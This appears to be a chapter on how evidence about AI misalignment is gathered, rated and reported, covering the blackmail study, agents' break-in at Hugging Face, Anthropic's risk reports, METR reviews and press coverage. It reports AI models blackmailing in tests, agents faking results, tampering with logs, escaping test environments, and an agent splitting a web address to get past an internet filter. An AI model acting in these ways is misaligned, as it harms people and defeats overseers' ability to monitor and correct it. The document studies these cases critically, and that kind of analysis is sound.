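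Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute object in *Lessons from a Chimp* to this kind of wording and to much else in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of language. Excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting it.

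Summerfield and colleagues first criticise the use of anecdotes. According to a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and posed as a blind person to trick him into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, which could not do so itself. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can illustrate a behaviour, but want researchers to report how often it occurred and under what circumstances.

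Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a suitable control. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between them much as a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, but its wavering over dessert would not be seen as dangerous.

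Words such as "pretending" and "willing" attribute intentions to the model. One well-known paper uses "pretending" or a related form 137 times. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves offstage.

The blackmail study avoids some of this criticism. It covered 16 models, reported rates, included a control condition and came with published code. But the control removed the pressure on the model, so it cannot distinguish a tendency to blackmail from a tendency to follow an obvious plot. To distinguish them, the researchers would have needed to keep the pressure and either leave an honest way out or hide the affair among dozens of irrelevant secrets. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the study provides relatively little evidence about how common blackmail would be in the real world. Anthropic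 largely agrees, so the two sides differ more over wording and emphasis than over the numbers.

The comparison with an actor also has a limit, because an actor's gun is a prop. An agent with a real email account can send a real threat, which would harm the recipient just as much if the model were only playing a part.

### Why researchers stage tests anyway

Rare behaviour is very hard to find by watching ordinary use. If a model did something disastrous once in a million sessions, reviewers would have to read about three million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. A scenario built to provoke the behaviour might reveal it within a hundred runs, before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic defends its study as an early warning for these reasons.

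Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can point to worst cases, but they deny that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They say that when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, that one call cannot show whether the player cheated or made a mistake. Both sides can be right, because a precaution needs less evidence than a factual claim, as with precautionary ratings. A single staged result may justify requiring human approval before an agent sends sensitive emails, but it does not justify telling the public how often agents blackmail people.

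Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic's researchers studied this by adding a notice to the blackmail scenario that asked Claude Opus 4 to first work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it stated that it was in an evaluation in 64.8%, that the situation was real in 21.4%, and did not commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it called the situation real and 6.5% of those in which it called the situation an evaluation.

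Anthropic suggests that staged tests may therefore understate misbehaviour in realistic settings. This is plausible but far from established. As Anthropic acknowledges, what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the researchers did not control which answer the model gave in each run. The notice itself also seems to have reduced blackmail, perhaps by prompting the model to think about its situation. Even if the model had resorted to blackmail in every run where it gave no clear answer, the overall rate would have been only about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice.

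According to Anthropic, in a 2026 incident its Mythos 5 model correctly recognised that a step it was considering would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Calling the situation a test went with worse behaviour in this case, whereas it went with better behaviour in the blackmail scenario. So nobody can convert a rate from a test into a rate in real use by applying a standard correction.

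Low rates of misbehaviour in tests deserve similar caution. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

### Observed incidents and the Senate hearing

By 2026, people who warned about misaligned agents could cite a real incident as well as tests set in fictional companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had scripted the break-in, but it happened during a cybersecurity evaluation rather than ordinary use. The incident is strong evidence that agents can behave this way outside a staged story, but it doesn't show how often they do so when customers use them.

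A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on 30 September. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". According to Painter's figures, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

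These figures are much more useful than the phrase "rogue AI" because they include the total number of agents and the setting, but they are still easy to misuse. About 7% of the agents took part, or 58% of those on the message board if every participant had joined it. Neither figure is the chance that a new agent would do the same. The agents influenced one another, so the evaluation was in some ways one observation rather than 10,000.

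Painter also attributed purposes to the agents. He said they had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to conceal it, and that the break-in was "an offshoot" of that more ambitious goal. Summerfield and colleagues would ask what justifies a word like "conceal". Here the evidence was specific actions, including attempts to interfere with logs and to disguise how the agents had completed their tasks. A listener can accept that these actions happened without accepting the claims about goals.

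Other witnesses offered different kinds of evidence. Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, defined scheming models in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) as ones that "knowingly deceive humans". That is an interpretation of behaviour and needs more support than a count of agents does. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that his personal guess was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He clearly labelled this as a guess, but a news summary could easily put it beside Painter's counts as if the two had the same backing.

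Outside the hearing, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message-board activity as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics replied that such language distracted from OpenAI's responsibility for its agents and its lax security. A writer for Fortune (2026) agreed about OpenAI's responsibility but thought the human comparison helped non-experts understand the event. The comparison may well help, but it also suggests lasting societies with their own aims, which the counts alone cannot establish.

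Incident counts from across the industry do not give a rate either, because they come without a total number of sessions to divide by. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In late September, Axios reported that leading companies were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The counts presumably differ because each source defines an incident differently and because some incidents have been investigated further than others. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public.

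### What Casar's letter asked for

Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents of its own in July, after reviewing 141,006 runs. In a letter of 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) told the company that its answers to his earlier questions were insufficient. His requests bear on different claims:

| What Casar asked for | What an answer would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Logs, task prompts and the models' written reasoning | What happened, and whether the instructions encouraged it |
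| Results of the "resampling and belief-testing experiments" Anthropic had mentioned | How often the behaviour recurs in similar conditions, and whether it depends on the model treating its surroundings as simulated |
| The period, models and types of evaluation behind the 141,006 runs, and whether the three incidents were the only ones | A rate for evaluations |
| How often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container | How often this happens in the company's own work |

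If the three incidents were the only ones in those runs, the rate would be about one in 47,000, with a Wilson interval from one in 138,000 to one in 16,000. But the interval assumes that the runs were independent and that the review caught every case. Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt its ability to catch them. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, and the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This doubt also applies to the blackmail study's statement that "we are not aware of instances", which offers little reassurance if nobody has searched properly.

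Anthropic had said that the protections on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that no outsider could evaluate that claim without the logs. His office had also asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the Hugging Face incident, along with a detailed timeline.

Raw logs can reveal attack methods or other people's data, so independent investigators may have to examine them privately. METR wants outside experts to have enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic had agreed to a METR review of its three incidents, and Casar asked for METR's full findings.

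Even complete answers would mostly describe evaluations and internal work. To estimate the rate among customers, a company would need reviewers to check a random sample of ordinary sessions for misbehaviour, with suitable privacy protections. It could also plant known cases in the sample to measure how many the reviewers miss. If they found 2 real cases in a million sessions but caught only half of the planted ones, the best estimate would be about 4 per million.

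## One-word risk ratings in company risk reports

No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe, so reviewers can't estimate the rate of AI catastrophes by sampling ordinary sessions. A developer has to argue from indirect evidence instead. A *risk report* is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, but most people who hear about it will hear only a word or two for each kind of danger, such as "low" for misalignment.

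### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot risk report as practice for reports that its safety policy might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) was only "moderately confident" that the models had no dangerous goals, but it still rated the overall risk very low because a model with such goals would also need the ability to act on them and get past the company's safeguards.

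The table shows how Anthropic's rating of this risk has changed.

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model | "low" |

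Anthropic reported a rise in risk before the label first changed in August. In April, it judged Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors but still rated the risk "very low". While developing the model, Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant danger at the model's level of capability, but that more capable models would require higher standards.

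Anthropic issued two versions of the April update. In one, it says it believes it has an achievable path to keeping risks low. In the other, it says it sees a path only to "significant improvement" on the failures it has already identified. Both versions give the same rating, even though the second assurance is much weaker.

Anthropic also renamed the category, from "Sabotage" in February to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August. Anyone comparing the two ratings is therefore comparing different models under different headings.

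### The August argument

The rating covers less than the word "misalignment" suggests. Anthropic leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document. The company counts a model's processing as misaligned only if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. The argument also covers only catastrophic harm and concentrates on eight ways it could happen, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, hiding a back door in code or secretly undermining safety research.

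Anthropic divides the misalignment that might cause such harm into three kinds:

- *Known* misalignment is any kind the company has reason to think exists, usually because it has seen examples.
- *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, so testers should have had plenty of chances to notice it.
- *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

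The risk from the eight pathways is then a sum over the three kinds:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_k P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ exists, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The equation is true by definition. Nobody can measure most of its terms, so Anthropic estimates them in words.

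| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, but with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Most of these judgements depend on Claim 1, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. The company's tests suggested that its models were poor at reasoning without writing out their thoughts, at disguising their actions and at choosing safe moments to misbehave. If models can't hide misbehaviour, the lack of any observed serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is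 probably true for now but doubts some of the evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

The last two claims cover what the sum leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is "low".

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence, none of which would be enough alone. Experience with earlier models supports rating unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely", as does the alignment assessment, a set of tests of the model's behaviour. A review of how Anthropic trained the current models supports a rating of "somewhat unlikely", as do experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models. The company combines all four and concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

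Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that the misalignment exists. Each "unlikely" line would reduce this to 20% if it were the only evidence, and each "somewhat unlikely" line would reduce it to 35%. Expressed as odds, these are 1 to 4 and 7 to 13. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{7}{13} \times \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.018$$

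which is a probability of about 1.8%. But all four lines partly depend on Claim 1. If there is a 15% chance that the models can hide well enough to make all four worthless, the probability rises to $0.85 \times 1.8\% + 0.15 \times 50\%$, or about 9%.

A reader of the risk report can't tell whether "low" means, for example, one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium" risk, and calls the report's conclusion "kind of vibey". American intelligence analysts, by contrast, have a table in which "unlikely" means a 20% to 45% chance.

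### How doubt builds up in a long argument

Some parts of the August argument hold only if every step does. For example, Anthropic argues that safeguards would probably stop most harm from the company's internal use of its models. Its reasoning is that a misaligned model would likely make several attempts to cause harm, and many of these would likely happen where the company monitors activity. Monitoring would then likely catch at least one, and staff would likely prevent the harm.

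Each step sounds reasonable on its own, but the conclusion depends on all four. If "likely" means 80%, the top of the American range, the probability that all four hold is $0.8^4$, or 41%. At the bottom of the range, 55%, it is 9%. Each step would need a probability of about 86% for the whole chain to reach even 55%. Calling each step likely therefore doesn't by itself justify calling the conclusion likely. Anthropic's claim could still be right, since the company may mean something much stronger than 80%, and filters that block an action outright could still work if the chain failed.

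The same problem arises in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One study worked out how confident an assessor would have to be in each part of a safety case with seven components. For 95% confidence overall, each component needed about 99.3%, because

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952$$

Overall confidence falls to 70% if confidence in each component is 95%, and to 48% if it is 90%. People rarely have 99.3% confidence in a claim about a new AI model's motives.

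The calculation assumes that the seven components are independent, which they seldom are. If all seven depend on one shared assumption, they may hold or fail together, and 95% confidence in each could give 95% overall. If instead no two components could ever fail together, the seven 5% chances of failure would add up to 35%, leaving 65% overall. Assuming independence gives 70%, which is close to the bottom of this range, so multiplying the confidence levels is a rather pessimistic way to combine steps that must all hold.

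Shared assumptions are more dangerous when several protections have to fail before anyone gets hurt. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards usually miss 30% of the harm from misaligned models. Multiplying gives 0.6%. But unnoticed misalignment has already escaped the company's checks, so safeguards that rely on similar checks will probably miss more of the harm. If they miss 90%, the result is 1.8%. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Claim 6. The equation is still correct, but anyone who uses it has to estimate how well safeguards would work against misalignment that has gone unnoticed. Anthropic's choice of "somewhat likely" suggests that it made some allowance for this.

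The seven-component calculation also doesn't apply to claims with several separate lines of support. In the invented example for Claim 3, dropping one of the "somewhat unlikely" lines of support raises the probability only from 1.8% to 3.3%. Dropping Claim 7 would matter much more, because the sum would then omit dangers of unknown size.

### Raising a rating because of doubt

Anthropic's claims lead to a rating of "very low" for the eight pathways, but the company rated the overall risk "low". It said the increase reflected greater uncertainty, and cited recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's view that the arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

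The decision seems to have been close. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the section, gave it access to internal documents and messages, and published its review. According to the model, the increase "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

Mowshowitz doubts that an overall rating of "very low" was ever justified. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low" in Claim 8. That is a separate risk that has to be added to the others, so the overall risk can't be smaller than it. The overall risk could be smaller only if Claim 8 were one of several factors to be multiplied together. Either "low" means a smaller risk in Claim 8 than in the overall rating, or the overall rating should have been at least "low" from the start.

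The increase itself could mean two things. One is that Anthropic's estimate of the risk really did go up, because even a convincing argument may be wrong. Suppose the argument implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the true figure is 3%. The overall chance is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 3\% = 0.39\%$$

If the recent incidents double the chance of a flaw to 20%, the result rises to 0.68%, although the argument's own estimate is still 0.1%. When an argument gives a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong can account for most of the risk. In that case "low" would simply be the company's best estimate.

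The other possibility is that Anthropic's best estimate was still "very low" and it chose "low" as a precaution. The company's explanation fits both possibilities, and a reader who sees only "low" won't know that the rating could mean either.

There is a good case for such caution, because Anthropic's checks had repeatedly missed problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that the July review found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. The fourth incident happened in January, before the company rated the risk "very low" in February. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as serious, which removes some but not all of the doubt, because the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models.

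A similar failure affected the biological weapons rating. According to The Next Web, the filters that block dangerous biology answers had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems exist.

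A company that allows for undiscovered failures will have to retract fewer ratings, and Batteux and colleagues' vaccine experiment suggests that this helps preserve trust. Raising a rating when the evidence is weak also gives a developer a reason to collect better evidence. And overrating a catastrophic risk is usually better than underrating it.

The case against one-word ratings is that readers can't tell whether a higher rating means the models are more dangerous or the evidence is weaker, and these call for different responses. Anthropic should respond to greater danger by restricting the models or strengthening its safeguards, and to weaker evidence by reading more logs, building new tests and letting more outsiders check its work. A later return to "very low" could likewise mean that the models had become safer or only that Anthropic had become surer about them.

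Anthropic's ratings have only loosely followed its own view of the risk. It left the rating unchanged in April, when it thought the risk had risen, then raised the rating in August, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Precautionary ratings can also make comparisons between companies unfair, because a developer that searches 481 million transcripts and discloses what it found may have a worse rating than one that never searched.

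On balance, the August increase in the risk rating was justified, because the incidents were real and the company's monitoring had missed them for months. But the reason for the increase matters as much as the new rating, and other people can easily leave out the reason when they repeat the rating.

### METR's reviews

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, judging separately whether a rating is right and whether the evidence supports it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR graded Anthropic's claims on the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether the reviewers agreed. Anthropic had argued in that section that the February models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately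 support this conclusion, which is different from finding it false.

METR made a similar distinction in October about the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

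METR's reviewers agreed with the "low" rating mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Those limits may disappear with the next release, whereas good safeguards might still work on a more capable model. Two people who both rate the risk "low" in August, but for different reasons, could therefore expect very different ratings a year later.

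In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, this time from automated research. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic had said they had not. Both could still call the risk "low" because Anthropic set the threshold to give warning well before the most dangerous kind of acceleration. Readers who see only the shared rating would miss the disagreement about how close that danger is.

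It is also unclear what METR and Anthropic have agreed on, because "low" has no numerical range. One could mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other 3%. Cotra warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An outsider can check whether a scan covered 141,000 transcripts, but only a catastrophe could later show that "low" was wrong, and even that might not.

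The value of a review depends on what the reviewers could see and what they could publish. METR saw unredacted drafts of the 2025 pilot and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. For the October review, it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR clarified some points and made minor wording changes, but did not change its conclusions.

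A developer's power to veto critical reviews is bad for readers even if the developer never uses it. The public sees only the reviews the developer allowed, and nobody outside the company can tell how many, if any, it blocked.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that on 15 October the company announced it was giving six METR staff access to nearly the same internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

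For the November work, METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers.

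That reason is plausible, since details of how a company accelerates its research could themselves be dangerous. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, though they know this because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

### How the press reported the change

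Axios ran the headline "Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger 'Model 2'". The article soon explains that the risks were still low, though not as low as before. "Rising" accurately describes the rating, but it suggests that the danger itself had grown. The headline also doesn't mention how large the danger was or that uncertainty had prompted the change, so someone who read nothing else could easily guess that the risk was high.

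The Next Web explained the uncertainty and quoted the sentence about "very low". But it wrote that Anthropic had raised "the number", and there is no number. It also said the increase reflected uncertainty, "not new evidence". The incidents were new evidence, both about how the models behaved and about how long the company took to notice. They made Anthropic less sure of its argument but did not directly show that a catastrophe was closer.

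SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) understated the severity of the risk whose rating rose to "low". That rating was for misalignment, a category that covers only catastrophic outcomes. A model tampering with an organisation's systems matters there because it could lead to one. The article said the category covered "smaller hazards", such as this tampering, and that a different category covered catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons. Its readers would have concluded that a minor problem had become slightly more likely.

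SiliconANGLE also wrote that Anthropic had disclosed its cybersecurity incidents in June, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the date as 30 July. Three days after the SiliconANGLE story, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated both the phrase "smaller hazards" and the June date. SC Media credited SiliconANGLE, but a reader who saw both articles might still have taken them for independent accounts.

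A Chinese news site, ifeng (2026), instead explained misalignment risk as the possibility that a model breaks its engineers' rules, whereas Anthropic's rating concerns whether such behaviour will contribute to a catastrophe. By ifeng's definition, "low" would be false, because the same article describes several cases of models breaking such rules. In one, a Mythos 5 agent that Anthropic had barred from using the internet split a web address into pieces to get past the filter.

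Even specialists used imprecise language. A blog post for security professionals, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), said that two of the report's categories had moved up "in severity". Only the risk ratings had changed, not the severity of a catastrophe. The post did point out, as most coverage did not, that Anthropic called the risk from automated research "low" with less conviction than before. But it said that this rating had stayed the same since February, whereas METR's first review describes the February argument as one for "very low".

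The OECD keeps a public list of AI incidents and hazards. One AI-generated entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), said that Anthropic would not release Model 2 "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks". But Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

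Anthropic may have had other reasons it didn't mention. Mowshowitz lists several possibilities, including that Model 2 was built for internal tasks or that the company thought it too dangerous to release. But the OECD entry states one of these guesses as fact. Its title is also misleading, because cybersecurity was not one of the dangers Anthropic rated in the report. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of the cybersecurity incidents.

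## Writing a finding so that each audience reads it correctly

Developers can make a finding's important qualifications hard to leave out, even though they cannot control how others retell it. Researchers have proposed several formats that report likelihood, evidence and severity separately, but some suit specialists better than the public.

### Belief and plausibility

People who want to know how worried to be about AI usually ask experts for "p(doom)", the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Georgetown centre CSET, Lohn (2026) argues that this number mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines a die with three of its six sides hidden. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank. Judging by these three, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but depending on the hidden sides, it could be from one in six to four in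 six.

Lohn would have experts divide a total weight of 1 into the evidence for a claim ($C$), the evidence against it ($N$) and the part that the evidence leaves open ($I$). *Belief* is the weight of the evidence for the claim, and *plausibility* is whatever the evidence against it does not rule out:

$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = 1 - N = C + I$$

Suppose evaluators give a weight of 0.3 to the evidence that a model has a dangerous capability and 0.2 to the evidence that it doesn't, and leave 0.5 uncommitted. The claim that the model has the capability then has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8, and the opposite claim has a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.7. Both claims can be quite plausible at once because their plausibilities, unlike their probabilities, can add up to more than 1.

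Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%. Lohn points out that someone could reach this figure by assigning a weight of 0.25 for and 0.75 against, or by assigning 0.001 for and 0.003 against and leaving 0.996 unassigned. In the second case, the person has almost no evidence either way, so a policymaker should probably look for some.

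To turn the weights back into a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for the claim by all the committed evidence. For the dangerous capability, this gives

$$\frac{C}{C+N} = \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.2} = 0.6$$

His formula assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the existing evidence. Splitting the uncommitted weight equally would give 0.55, which is close to the formula's result. But for the person who left 0.996 uncommitted, the formula gives 25% and an equal split gives about 50%. When people know almost nothing, their probability depends mostly on how they divide the uncommitted weight, which is a good reason to report that weight too.

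The method can give very different results depending on which standard rule is used to combine experts' weights. Lohn considers two independent experts who assign weights of 0.15 and 0.20 to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule sets aside the conflict between them and gives a belief and a plausibility of 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. He also doesn't promise more accurate estimates, since experts still have to invent the weights.

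The vocabulary is a bigger obstacle for the public. A newspaper reader who sees "plausibility 0.8" will probably take it to mean an 80% chance. But a claim nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 1, because there is no evidence against it. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may motivate stronger policies, but officials who mistook them for likelihoods would be acting on a misunderstanding. He also suggests that policymakers who ask for a probability should then ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Those questions are useful even without numerical answers.

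### A probability and the knowledge behind it

Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger, recommends keeping the probability but adding a judgement about the strength of the knowledge behind it. A podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025) gives a typical example, where the likelihood of a deadly event is judged to be below 1% and the knowledge supporting this judgement is strong.

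Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, write a probability as $P(A \mid K)$, where $A$ is an event and $K$ is the analyst's background knowledge. For example, engineers may estimate the chance that a gas leak on an oil platform will ignite by using a very crude model of how the gas spreads. They can still give a number, but Flage and Aven want them to mention the crude model beside it. The uncertainty counts as minor only if all of these conditions hold:

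- Experts understand the phenomena well, and their models predict accurately.
- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- There is plenty of reliable data.
- Experts broadly agree.

Uncertainty is significant if even one condition clearly fails, for instance because there is no reliable data. Flage and Aven also ask how much an assumption would have to change to alter the conclusion. An uncertain assumption matters little if only an unrealistic change in it would alter the decision.

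By these criteria, uncertainty about real use would be significant for the hijacked assistant and for nearly every other new AI system, because data are usually scarce and experts often disagree. Readers would learn little from the rating alone, so the writer also needs to give the reason for it. *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025) similarly calls for more debate about how well strength-of-knowledge ratings work in reports that summarise many risks.

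*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criteria in a proposed "AI Risk Report Card", which has separate boxes for severity, random variation and lack of knowledge. In its example, a language model ranks the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. A ranking counts as discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the other's. This was true in 55% of cases, with a narrow interval of 54% to 57%. But when the researchers used another common threshold, about 67%, the share fell to 21%. The interval does not reflect this dependence on the threshold, but the box for lack of knowledge includes a warning that experts disagree about what counts as harm.

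The example card undoes some of this good work with an overall verdict in capital letters: "VERY HIGH RISK (Moderate harm and high uncertainty)". A hurried reader could easily conclude that the researchers found a very high risk, when part of the rating comes from how little they know. The card would be clearer without that line.

### Two figures for one decision

Although one probability seems easier to act on than two figures, an analyst who gives only one has already decided how to treat the missing evidence. Customers deciding whether to keep using the assistant might have treated it differently. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) point out that the analyst and the decision maker are usually different people. They are replying to the position they call "probability is perfect", which may make the second figure look redundant. In ASIS International's *Refining Risk Management* (2011), Aven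 also says that stakeholders may not be satisfied with a probability that expresses only the analysts' subjective judgements.

Lohn replies that the burden is low because policymakers only have to ask two more questions in familiar words. That is true for an official who can question an expert, but less so for someone reading alone.

The second figure matters only when it could change the decision. In the earlier example, safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of 2%. A belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8 are both far above that, so the reader can adopt the safeguards and ignore the difference. But if a measure is worthwhile only above 50%, the two figures fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, and the decision depends on evidence that nobody has yet. A reader given only "60%" would not know this. This is a rough guide, because Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always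 lower and upper limits on a probability.

Most readers therefore need one estimate, then a sentence on how far to trust it. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, from the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit for British analysts, advises analysts asked for a "best estimate" to find out how the client will use it. It also recommends putting the two or three most important caveats at the front, because a long list is unhelpful and caveats tend to disappear as a message passes up an organisation.

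### The International AI Safety Report's evidence language

Governments also receive assessments that cover many AI risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. In the introduction, Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the evidence "uneven" and sort it by type instead of grading it. They report robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but only modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments for others, especially those that depend on future capabilities.

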